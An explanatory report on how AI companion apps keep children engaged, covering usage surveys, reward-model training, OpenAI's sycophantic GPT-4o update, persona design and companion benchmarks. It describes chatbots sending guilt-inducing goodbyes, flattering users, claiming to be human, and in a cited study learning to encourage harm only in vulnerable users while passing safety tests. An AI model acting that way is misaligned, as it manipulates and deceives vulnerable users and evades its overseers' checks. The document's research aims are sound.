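# Engagement Optimization and Manipulative Design Aimed at Children in AI Companions

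## What AI companions are and how many children use them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, romantic partner, confidant or character in a long-running story. It runs on a large language model, the same kind of program that runs ChatGPT. The company or the user gives it a persona with a name, character, voice and backstory, and many products keep a memory of earlier conversations, so the persona seems to know the user. Many companies earn more when people talk to their companions longer and more often, and many of those people are under 18. Regulators now treat companions as a separate subject. In November, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published a discussion paper titled *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

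An invented but ordinary case shows the disagreement. A 13-year-old has talked to the same character every evening for a month. At half past ten she types that she has to sleep. The character answers that it has been waiting all day to tell her something, and asks whether she is really going already. She stays another twenty minutes. A supporter of these products would call that reply competent fiction, because a needy friend in a story talks that way, the girl knows she is talking to software, and she can close the app. A critic would call it a sales technique in a friend's voice, because nobody had been waiting all day, the line appeared exactly when she tried to leave, and the company gained from the twenty minutes. The transcript alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show why the system produced that line or whether a 13-year-old can ignore it.

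### Companion apps, general assistants and toys

Dedicated companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Chai offer a relationship with an AI as their product. Claypool (2026), who is campaigning for restrictions, quotes the companies' own marketing in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen. Replika's website promises a companion "Always on your side", and Character.AI once advertised "AI that feels alive". *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), an interview published by UNICEF, describes the companions' features, based on Firmino's study of more than 100 companions, eleven of them in depth. Users can set the companion's face and temperament and buy it virtual flowers or chocolates. The companion can text first, send voice notes and "selfies", join audio calls and bring up personal details from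 earlier chats.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI have other main uses, but a child can use any of them for company. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes a hypothetical pupil who finishes a maths problem and then asks the same chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to them. A user can become attached to a general assistant without installing a companion app or deciding to start a relationship. Claypool recounts that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested loudly.

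AI toys put a chatbot inside a doll, robot or stuffed animal, so children who can't yet type can use them. The surveys below had no respondents under eight, so they provide little information about these toys.

Labeling an app for adults does not keep children out. Most of the apps Firmino examined relied on a self-declared age, a basic email sign-up or open guest access, and several let new users start chatting without any check. Commercial market data don't show how many children use companion apps. The analytics firm Appfigures counted at least 337 revenue-earning companion products worldwide in 2025 and found that 65% of users were aged 18 to 24, but Claypool points out that its data exclude everyone under 18.

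### How many children use them

The remaining evidence comes from surveys, and their headline numbers differ widely. The newest numbers come from Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), released on 24 November. Three surveys cover the United States. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is from the Pew Research Center. The other two are from the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media: *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a much-quoted survey on companions, and *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a broader census.

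| Survey | Respondents | Any use | Use for company or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 2,004 UK children aged 8–17 and their parents, Aug–Sept 2026 | 81% of those online used a chatbot in the past six months | 9% of chatbot users: for company or someone to talk to |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | 86% use some form of AI; 67% have used a chatbot | 37% of AI users: discussing feelings or personal problems |
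| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17 and a parent of each, Sept–Oct 2025 | 64% use chatbots | 16% of all teens: casual conversation; 12%: emotional support or advice |
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17, Apr–May 2025 | – | 72% had used an "AI companion"; 52% did so at least a few times a month |

The widely cited 72% figure for teens' use of AI companions needs the most careful reading. Robb and Mann's questionnaire, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) describes it, defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". That definition covers Character.AI and Replika, but it can also cover ChatGPT and Claude. In a Pew survey a few months later, McClain and colleagues asked teens of the same ages in the same country whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", and only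 64% said yes. Companion users should be a subset of chatbot users, so the companion figure should not be the higher of the two.

Some of the gap may come from sampling. EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports that Robb and Mann's sample included 719 teens from a probability panel, which invites people at random, and 341 from a panel that does not. Verb tense may also contribute, since "have used" includes a teen who tried a chatbot once and "ever use" may not. But the most likely explanation is that many teens who had chatted with ChatGPT for fun thought the phrase about digital friends applied to them.

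Education Week (2025) reports that about a third of the companion users in that survey had used one for social interaction, roughly one in five to practise conversation or social skills, and more than one in ten for emotional support or mental health advice. About a third used companions because they are entertaining. Accounts of the survey differ on how many teens are regular users. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for California school boards, gives the figure as 52%, apparently of all teens, while Axios gives it as more than half of the 72% who have used companions, which could mean as few as 37% of teens.

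Accounts of Ofcom's figures also differ on the ages covered. Children of the Digital Age gives the 81% for online children aged 8 to 17, whereas Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it for ages 11 to 17, so it is unclear whether the figure includes children aged 8 to 10. Both give the same 9% figure, and Telecompaper adds that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily.

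The results are easier to compare as shares of all children in each survey's population. Nine percent of Ofcom's chatbot users is about 7% of online children, if the 81% figure covers the whole age range. Pew's figures are already shares of all teens, with 12% using chatbots for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation. The 37% in the Common Sense Media census is about 32% of all children aged 9 to 17. The share of children who have turned to a chatbot for something personal therefore ranges from about 7% to about 32%, depending on the country, the ages and above all the wording. A single question about a quarrel would count as "discussing your feelings or personal problems", while many children would resist saying they use a chatbot "for company". None of these figures isolates dedicated companion apps. When Common Sense Media asked children which AI they use most, 40% named ChatGPT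 and 24% a Google product, and no companion app appears among the published answers.

Few children would still turn to a chatbot first with a personal problem. In the same census, 56% would go first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16% would start with a chatbot. Pew found that 21% of Black teens had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic teens and 8% of White teens. In the UK, Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) found that 16% of vulnerable children, a group that includes those with disabilities or special educational plans, used chatbots because they wanted a friend. An average of 7% or 12% can therefore hide groups of children for whom chatbots are a much bigger part of life.

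McClain and colleagues found that 51% of parents believed their teen used chatbots, while 64% of teens said they did. Emotional support was the only use on the study's list that a majority of parents (58%) objected to.

### Liking, engagement optimization and manipulation

High use does not show that anyone is doing anything wrong. People in this debate often conflate three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

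One reason many children use AI companions is that they enjoy them. In the Common Sense Media census, 89% of young AI users use AI for entertainment or fun. A child may spend an hour on a detective story with a chatbot character because the story is good.

A second claim is that the company optimizes for engagement, meaning it trains, selects or designs the product to raise a measured quantity, such as session length, messages sent or the share of users who come back after a week. This claim is about the company's internal practices, so the evidence for it includes training methods and product experiments. Claypool argues that the "attention economy" rewards firms for maximizing their number of users, the time those users spend and the sensitive information they divulge, which gives firms a strong incentive to exploit the harmful properties of their products. That incentive exists, but a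 firm can also raise engagement by fixing slow replies or writing better characters, so a claim of exploitation needs evidence for each feature.

The third claim is about manipulation, which means steering users' choices by exploiting a weakness or bypassing deliberation. The time people spend on an app can't show whether its design is manipulative. Claypool cites average use of up to 93 minutes a day on Character.AI, but users could spend that long because they enjoy it, because it is skilfully designed to keep them, or because it manipulates them.

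A working test starts from the choice at stake: to stay, to come back, to pay or to disclose something. A feature that pushes the child towards one of those choices is manipulative if it meets either of two conditions:

- It depends on the child not understanding it. The push would lose most of its force if the child knew how the feature worked and why the company had put it there.
- It draws its force from a weakness, such as loneliness, guilt, tiredness or fear of missing out, and offers the child nothing that they would endorse on reflection.

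The second condition is there because understanding is often not enough. Adults cry at films they know are fiction, and a girl who knows her companion is software may still feel bad about abandoning it. Asking children the next morning whether they are glad they stayed would be a crude but useful check.

The test deliberately excludes intent, because a system trained to maximize conversation length could learn to produce guilt-inducing goodbyes without any employee asking for them, and the effect on the child would be the same. The test applies to patterns as well as single messages. Children of the Digital Age, discussing Ofcom's paper, notes that the concern may lie in how an interaction develops over time, even when no individual reply is objectionable.

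In the bedtime case, the line about waiting all day fairly clearly fails the test because it is false, comes as the child is leaving, and works through guilt and curiosity. A notice that the chat will still be there tomorrow would easily pass. Cases where the child wrote the neediness into the character are harder. If a 16-year-old asked for a jealous vampire, it is much less clear whether that request excuses the vampire's plea at midnight on a school night, and the answer probably depends on the user's age.

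### Why age matters

The standard for judging such cases is the best interests principle in Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires that the child's best interests be a primary consideration in actions concerning children. What serves those interests depends partly on what children can't yet do for themselves.

Self-control is still developing through adolescence, and products with no natural stopping point require a lot of it. Common Sense Media cites its own 2023 research on phones, which found that over two-thirds of 11- to 17-year-olds had trouble stopping once they had started using technology, or used it to escape negative feelings. The citation gives no comparable figure for adults, many of whom would presumably say the same. But children have had less practice at stopping, and they have more to lose when late-night use cuts into their sleep.

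Children also have to recognise a commercial motive before they can discount it, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In the 2026 census, 71% of children knew that a chatbot company might use what they type to train its AI, so most have some idea that their words are worth something. Only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Neither question covered whether children realise that the company may profit when they stay, which matters most for companions. A companion's plea to stay looks more like a message from a friend than an advertisement.

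Firmino cites research in which children were more likely than adults to treat chatbots as human, and one study in which children told a friendly-looking robot more about their mental health than they told an adult. In the Common Sense Media census, one respondent wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend," and a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

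Children's use of AI varies with age. In that census, 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17. The older teenagers also bring more judgment to these conversations, while a nine-year-old is probably less able to tell what they are talking to.

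## How chatbots are trained and tested to keep users talking

Some of the best evidence on engagement optimization comes from engineers at Chai and Meta, who have described how they trained chatbots to hold users' attention and what happened when they tested those chatbots on real users.

### The optimization loop

A company that trains a chatbot this way repeats a cycle:

1. It logs conversations between users and the current version of the chatbot.
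2. It labels each logged reply with something the user did next, such as answering, tapping a heart or coming back the following day. The label is a proxy, which means engineers can count it automatically and hope it tracks what they care about.
3. It trains a reward model on those labels. This second program reads a conversation and a possible reply, and outputs a score that predicts how the user will react.
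4. It uses the scores to change what users see. It can train the chatbot further, so that high-scoring replies become more likely, or have the chatbot draft several replies each time and send only the best-scoring one.
5. It runs an A/B test, which assigns some users at random to the new version and others to the old one, and compares their engagement.
6. It releases the winner, whose conversations become the logs for the next round.

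Engineers call the drafting method in step 4 best-of-N selection. If c is the conversation so far, r₁ to r_N are the candidate replies and R is the reward model's score, then:

reply sent = argmax R(c, r), over r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

"Argmax" means the candidate for which the score is highest. The usual yardstick in step 5 is retention:

day-X retention = (users who chat on day X after their first conversation) ÷ (all users in the starting group)

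*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) says that companies often want to maximize retention above all. But day-30 retention takes a month to measure, so training usually uses quicker signals, such as whether the user replied.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The 13-year-old from the bedtime case tells the chatbot she has to sleep. The chatbot drafts four replies, and a reward model predicts how many more messages she would send that night after each one.

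| Candidate reply | Chance she answers | Messages if she does | Expected further messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good night, sleep well." | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| "Good night. The story will still be here tomorrow." | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| "Before you go, what was the best part of your day?" | 60% | 5 | 3.0 |
| "Already? I've been waiting all day to tell you something." | 40% | 15 | 6.0 |

The app sends the clingy reply, although nobody at the company asked for clinginess. The reply's score is high because users in the logs who saw similar lines at similar moments later sent more messages on average.

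Six children in ten would ignore the line and go to bed, and it wins on average only because the other four stay up for a long time. The winning reply also depends on the choice of label. If the company had trained the reward model to predict whether she answers at all, the question about her day would have won by 60% to 40%. Training it to predict whether she returns the next day might have favoured the promise that the story will still be there.

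### The Chai experiment

Irvine and colleagues ran this kind of selection on the companion app Chai. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They trained the reward model on a log of 50 million partial conversations, which recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards and whether the user had pressed the button for a different reply.

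In short A/B tests, the team tracked conversation length for about twelve hours. In a longer test, they followed new users for thirty days and compared the chatbot without a reward model to three versions of it, each using a different reward model to choose the best of several draft replies.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
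| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 1,000 of 10,000 new users had still been chatting on day 30 without a reward model (an invented baseline), the best version would have kept about 1,303.

Of the three reward models, the one that prolonged conversations the most increased retention the least. Avoiding replies that users disliked barely lengthened chats but doubled the retention gain. A firm that wants to retain users therefore has a reason to fix bad replies as well as to prolong conversations. Combining the two labels gave the highest retention, but the margins of error, about 4.5 points each, are too wide to say that the continuation label added anything.

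In other tests, conversation length rose by as much as 70%, and each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about eleven percentage points to the gain. Sampling sixteen drafts instead of four added nearly 14% more but took four times as much computing power. The paper is rough, with an X in place of a few figures, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size. Its metrics were conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention, none of which can show whether a reply was manipulative.

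### Meta's larger version

Meta has since used the loop on a much bigger product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to raise engagement "breadth", the average share of measurement periods in which a user was active, and "depth", the amount of use among people who used the product at all. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

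Meta relied less than Chai on what users did after a reply. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Meta used predictions of whether the user would answer within ten minutes, or give a thumbs-up, only to help choose which replies to train on. Nie and colleagues kept these predictions out of the main reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model on its own scored replies, because they were easy to game. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so the thumbs-up prediction favoured flattery.

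Even so, the twelfth version was over-optimized for the reward model. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but real engagement depth fell by 2.9% and the replies contained more emojis. The team now tries to keep that win rate below 65%. This limit protects the engagement figures from a faulty reward model, but does not address whether the engagement is good for the user.

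Many of the improvements were harmless or welcome. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and needless refusals later became rarer. This supports the companies' argument that people come back to a product that works, although a model that follows instructions better will also play a jealous character more convincingly. The team's list of its most significant response metrics covers length, emojis, tone, refusals and formatting, but not dependency or regret.

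In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), trained versions of the model behind the Meta AI assistant partly on the heart reactions that users leave on replies. They chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

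But users often leave a heart on a goodbye, and the chatbot learned this pattern. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it ended some conversations for no reason. The same general method can produce a chatbot that tries to prolong conversations or one that keeps ending them, depending on the label used in training.

### Manipulation without intent

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If guilt keeps some users talking, replies that induce guilt will score well and become more common, even if nobody at the company has noticed them. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable failure of this kind. When people's ratings reward affirmation, models learn to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing.

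*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in logs from heavy users, a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient were also associated with longer conversations. These are correlations, and people who are already infatuated will naturally talk more. But a reward model trained on continuation labels would probably still score such messages highly, because it learns correlations whether or not the messages cause anyone to stay.

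Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the most direct experiment on manipulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and retrained it over several rounds on positive and negative feedback from users played by other language models. In one setting, these simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft. When they rewarded encouragement to act on those temptations, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds.

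The team then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way, and gave those users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. Nobody instructed it to find vulnerable people. It learned to tell the groups apart because they gave positive feedback to different responses. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

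Williams and colleagues built the susceptible users' reactions into the simulation, so their result shows what training can do if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Applying this result to children is an inference. Children would fit the pattern if they react differently from adults to pleading or flattery and if their messages reveal their age, which they often will. The published Chai and Meta results are averages over groups of users, so they can't reveal a pattern that affects a small group.

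Later work with real people supports part of the argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might disempower users by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave potentially disempowering exchanges a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline, and a model trained on human preferences did not reliably discourage such exchanges. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, and sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the models. Both studies suggest that real feedback contains the bias that training on it would exploit, though neither shows a deployed chatbot singling out vulnerable users as the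 simulated one did.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and gave its own explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

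The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), attributes the sycophancy more simply to training that put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

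OpenAI didn't catch the problem before release because its tests had no specific measure of sycophancy and the other results looked good. In the A/B test, users liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user data and released it.

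The A/B test found the version that people preferred and returned to, but once the update reached everyone, OpenAI's most vocal users immediately complained about the flattery. People can reward individual replies in the moment and still object when they notice the pattern across them.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised changes to the company's training techniques. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said in a comment reprinted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

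The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because it restored a March version that Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that chief executive Sam Altman called too sycophantic. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, which was less validating, the default. Researchers at Stanford and Common Sense Media found that it detected mental health problems better but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

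### What companies measure, and what outsiders infer

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. The company said it does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

Nothing in the reporting contradicts the claim about time spent. But return rates also measure engagement, and as the April A/B test had shown a few months earlier, they don't reveal whether users come back because a chatbot is useful or because it flatters them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by that April. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active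 users by 5% by the end of the year. This was a business target, and the memo doesn't show that engineers trained the model on daily use. OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback.

The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports, based on two people's accounts, that Musk championed a metric at his company xAI called "user active seconds", which counts how long people spend conversing with the chatbot Grok. These accounts describe what management wanted, but they don't establish whether the metric was also used as a training reward.

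Chai and Meta are the best documented because their own engineers published the metrics, though Chai's paper is from 2023 and Meta's released versions run only to April 2025. Far less is public about Character.AI and Replika, whose design and methods Nie and colleagues call "opaque". Critics may well be right that Character.AI and Replika optimize for engagement as Chai did, but so far they are inferring this from the companies' incentives and their products' behaviour.

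### Why a filter for children leaves the objective in place

Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks manipulative replies to users under 18. The selection rule becomes:

reply sent = argmax R(c, r), over those r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N} that pass the filter

The filter does not change R. In the worked example, it removes the line about waiting all day, so the app sends the reply with the next-highest score, the question about the best part of her day. That reply is kinder, so the filter does some good, but the question would probably also keep her up. The two replies that let her go to bed still score lowest.

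Training the chatbot on the filtered replies can push it towards manipulation that the filter doesn't recognise. Williams and colleagues saw this in a simulated booking service, where the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect. Filtering still often reduced harmful behaviour in their experiments. Mixing in ordinary safety training worked less well, and could improve a model's score on safety tests without making it much less harmful.

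Filters meant to protect children also depend on the app identifying which users are children, and many apps only ask users their age. A filter that judges one message at a time will also miss patterns across conversations, such as a companion asking one more harmless question at the end of every evening. Meta's characters passed safety checks when users created them and again during live chats, but the training goal was still engagement.

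A company can change what a chatbot is optimized for by changing the label, the reward or the test used to choose which version to release. *WildReward* (2026), for instance, describes a reward model trained on users' replies, in which merely continuing the conversation counts as neutral and a reply counts as positive engagement only if it shows clear positive emotion. This removes the direct reward for keeping someone talking, though flattery could still be rewarded if it draws enthusiastic replies. A company could also leave children's conversations out of engagement training, or penalize replies that delay a child who has said goodbye, a tactic covered in a later section.

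A label for what a child would endorse on reflection would be better still, but it is much harder to collect. Han and colleagues warn that even long-term retention, which a company can count, is hard for a reward model to predict from single replies. The logs don't show whether a child is glad the next morning that she stayed up, so someone would have to ask her.

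## How a simulated personality creates intimacy

A reward model can favour a clingy goodbye only if the chatbot writes one. The line about waiting all day makes sense only if it comes from a character who can wait, miss people and have news to tell. Companion apps build such characters from a few parts, most of them technically simple.

### The parts of a companion

The persona usually comes from a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally can't see. In the bedtime case, it might tell the model to write as Mia, a sarcastic 16-year-old who loves horror films and hates being left out. Mia doesn't exist between messages. Each time the girl types something, the app sends the model the description again along with the recent conversation, and the model writes what such a person would plausibly say next. To the girl, Mia seems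 like the same person each evening, with steady tastes and moods.

A model playing a person will claim to have feelings almost automatically, because models learn from text by people, who constantly write about theirs. Some models do it even without a persona. For *INTIMA*, a benchmark of companion behaviour, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent Google's Gemma-3 a grateful message from a lonely-sounding user. Gemma-3 replied that it doesn't experience things the way humans do, but then added that the message "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)".

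Mia might also admit that she has no real friends and ask whether the girl ever feels like that. People tend to answer a confidence with one of their own, which is called reciprocal self-disclosure. Kaffee and colleagues cite earlier research that lists invitations to confide, promises of availability and the word "we" among the habits that strengthen one-sided bonds. The exchange is lopsided because the girl shares a true secret in response to one the model made up.

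A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Apps add memory by saving notes, such as "Ella ignored her at lunch", searching them when a new message arrives and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. The next evening, Mia can ask whether Ella has said sorry. Saving and retrieving the note costs the company almost nothing, but the girl has learned from people that someone who remembers a small hurt has been thinking about her. New York's limit on memory, covered in a later section, concerns this component.

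Training on users' reactions tends to produce constant agreement without a separate feature, as the previous section explained. To the girl, this feels like having a friend who takes her side in every quarrel. Robert Mahari of Stanford, in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), describes companions as personas that users craft to suit themselves and that have no needs of their own. Mia claims to have needs when the girl tries to leave, but never needs that would deprive the girl of anything, such as needing to rest when the girl wants to talk.

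A speech model can read the replies aloud, and an image generator can draw the same face in every "selfie". A voice that laughs or hesitates suggests feeling even when the words are bland. Firmino and Vosloo report that around 28% of the apps in Firmino's research featured hyper-feminised characters for romantic or sexual interaction, while only about 1% offered male equivalents.

Giving a companion chatbot a familiar role lets it gain a user's trust without earning it over time. Jeff Horwitz's 2025 Reuters stories, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describe "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that introduced itself as the user's "older sister and confidante". A confidante is usually someone you have known for years, but a few words in a system prompt give a chatbot the same standing from its first message. Roles such as "girlfriend" and "stepmother"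 work the same way.

Meta wrote Billie itself, but users make most of the characters on its platforms by filling in a template, and the text they enter shapes how the model behaves. A child can therefore create a character as jealous or devoted as they want, or meet one that an adult stranger wrote for other adults.

### Why the parts work together

Psychologists call a one-sided bond that feels mutual "parasocial". Horton and Wohl described it in 1956 to explain why audiences felt they knew media personalities who had never heard of them. Companions fit the description, with the large difference that Mia's replies depend on what the girl has told her, whereas a presenter says the same thing to everyone. The more the girl reveals, the more material the app has for replies that make it seem to understand her, and the easier it becomes for her to confide in it again. Kaffee and colleagues call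 the result an illusion of two-way communication in a relationship that is still one-sided.

They also draw on attachment theory, the study of how people come to rely on others for security. A companion is always available, appears responsive and carries no obvious risk of rejection or gossip. Few 13-year-olds have a friend who offers all of that. The pull isn't equal for everyone. Kaffee and colleagues cite research in which anxiously attached people were more likely to treat AI as human and seek validation from it.

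*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reviews research in which responsiveness, memory and repeated contact produced a sense of reciprocity even in users who understood that the system was artificial. Its own analysis of teen-relevant Reddit discussions found users confiding in companions, exploring identities and rehearsing relationships with them, but also becoming attached to them and substituting them for other people. Reddit posters are hardly typical teenagers, but it seems significant that the benefits and the problems came from the same kind of relationship.

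### Asking a companion whether it is human

In early November 2026, the technology law scholar Phillips asked chatbots on five companion services whether they were human. Five of the seven characters quoted in *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips's post for the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), claimed to be. On Character.AI, a time traveller said yes and an Oscar Wilde character answered "quite human, I assure you". Another time traveller, on Kindroid, answered "I am, mostly". A Nomi chatbot said it "definitely" thought it was human, but when Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, it couldn't say whether it was one itself. On Nastia, one character said it was "not quite human", while another said it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked whether Phillips had been talking to "sketchy characters". Only Pi said plainly that it was an AI.

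These are single conversations with one adult, so they show that companions still make this claim, but not how often. Some of the claims are also defensible. The Oscar Wilde character, for example, is human in the story, and few users will think that Wilde is texting them. The Nastia character had no such story, and a child who asked it a sincere question would have been lied to.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes rules to separate the two situations. A model may stay in role when a user asks "Are you the captain of the starship?" or "Are you my girlfriend?", but it must disclose that it is an AI when a user asks whether it is human, and break the role-play when a user steps outside the story to check. Even Oscar Wilde's answer fails under those rules. That seems right for children, because an unnecessary disclosure only interrupts one scene.

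A harder problem is that people often don't ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), which classifies the ways people probe a chatbot's identity, has a separate category for questions about its life, background or emotions that never mention AI. *Disclosure By Design* would not require disclosure in reply to "Do you feel lonely sometimes?", yet that may be how a nine-year-old would ask. A chatbot can disclose without dropping its character. The scoring rules in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) count a denial of having human experiences as disclosure, even if the model goes on speaking in character.

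A written notice that a chatbot is AI is weak protection when its persona claims to be human. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old American who was cognitively impaired after a stroke, repeatedly asked Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie whether it was real. The chatbot insisted that it was and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the meeting and died of his injuries. The chat had begun with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, stayed beside the persona's picture. Wongbandue was a vulnerable adult, so his case can't show how a child would react.

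### Benchmarks of companion behaviour

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these behaviours more systematically in *DarkBench*. They gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and three other language models judged every reply. Three of the categories matter most here: "user retention" (trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is), "anthropomorphization" (implying that the chatbot is a person), and sycophancy.

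| Model | Fosters friendship | Implies it is a person | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 60% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 33% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 14% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 34% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 76% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 1% | 3% |
| Average of all 14 | 77% | 35% | 13% |

These models are no longer current, and the rates describe replies to prompts written to provoke the behaviour, so they don't mean that models fostered friendship in 77% of ordinary chats. The differences between columns are more useful. Claude 3 Opus fostered friendship as often as GPT-4o but rarely posed as a person and almost never flattered users, which suggests that developers can separate these behaviours.

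INTIMA focuses on companionship. To build it, Kaffee and colleagues read 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional experiences with chatbots and listed 31 user behaviours, such as naming the AI, grieving with it or preferring it to people. Three language models each wrote four prompts per behaviour, and the team dropped four poor ones, leaving 368. Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply to these prompts low, medium or high on eight traits. Four reinforce companionship (sycophancy, human-like expression, attempts to prolong the chat and isolation from other people). The other four maintain boundaries (pointing the user to other people, admitting professional limits, admitting a program's limits and refusing to act human).

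All four models reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet in between. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude was the most likely to resist the human role and direct them to people. But when users revealed a vulnerability such as depression or loneliness, Claude set as few boundaries as Gemma-3, and o3-mini set more. Isolation was the rarest trait in every model.

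Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just as users become more vulnerable, which fits Claude and Gemma-3 better than o3-mini and Phi-4. The scoring also treats much ordinary kindness as reinforcement, since a follow-up question can count as an attempt to prolong the chat. The use of a single judge seems a smaller problem, because *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA's categories with three judges and found that all three ratings differed in about 1.57% of cases, compared with the 22% expected from random ratings.

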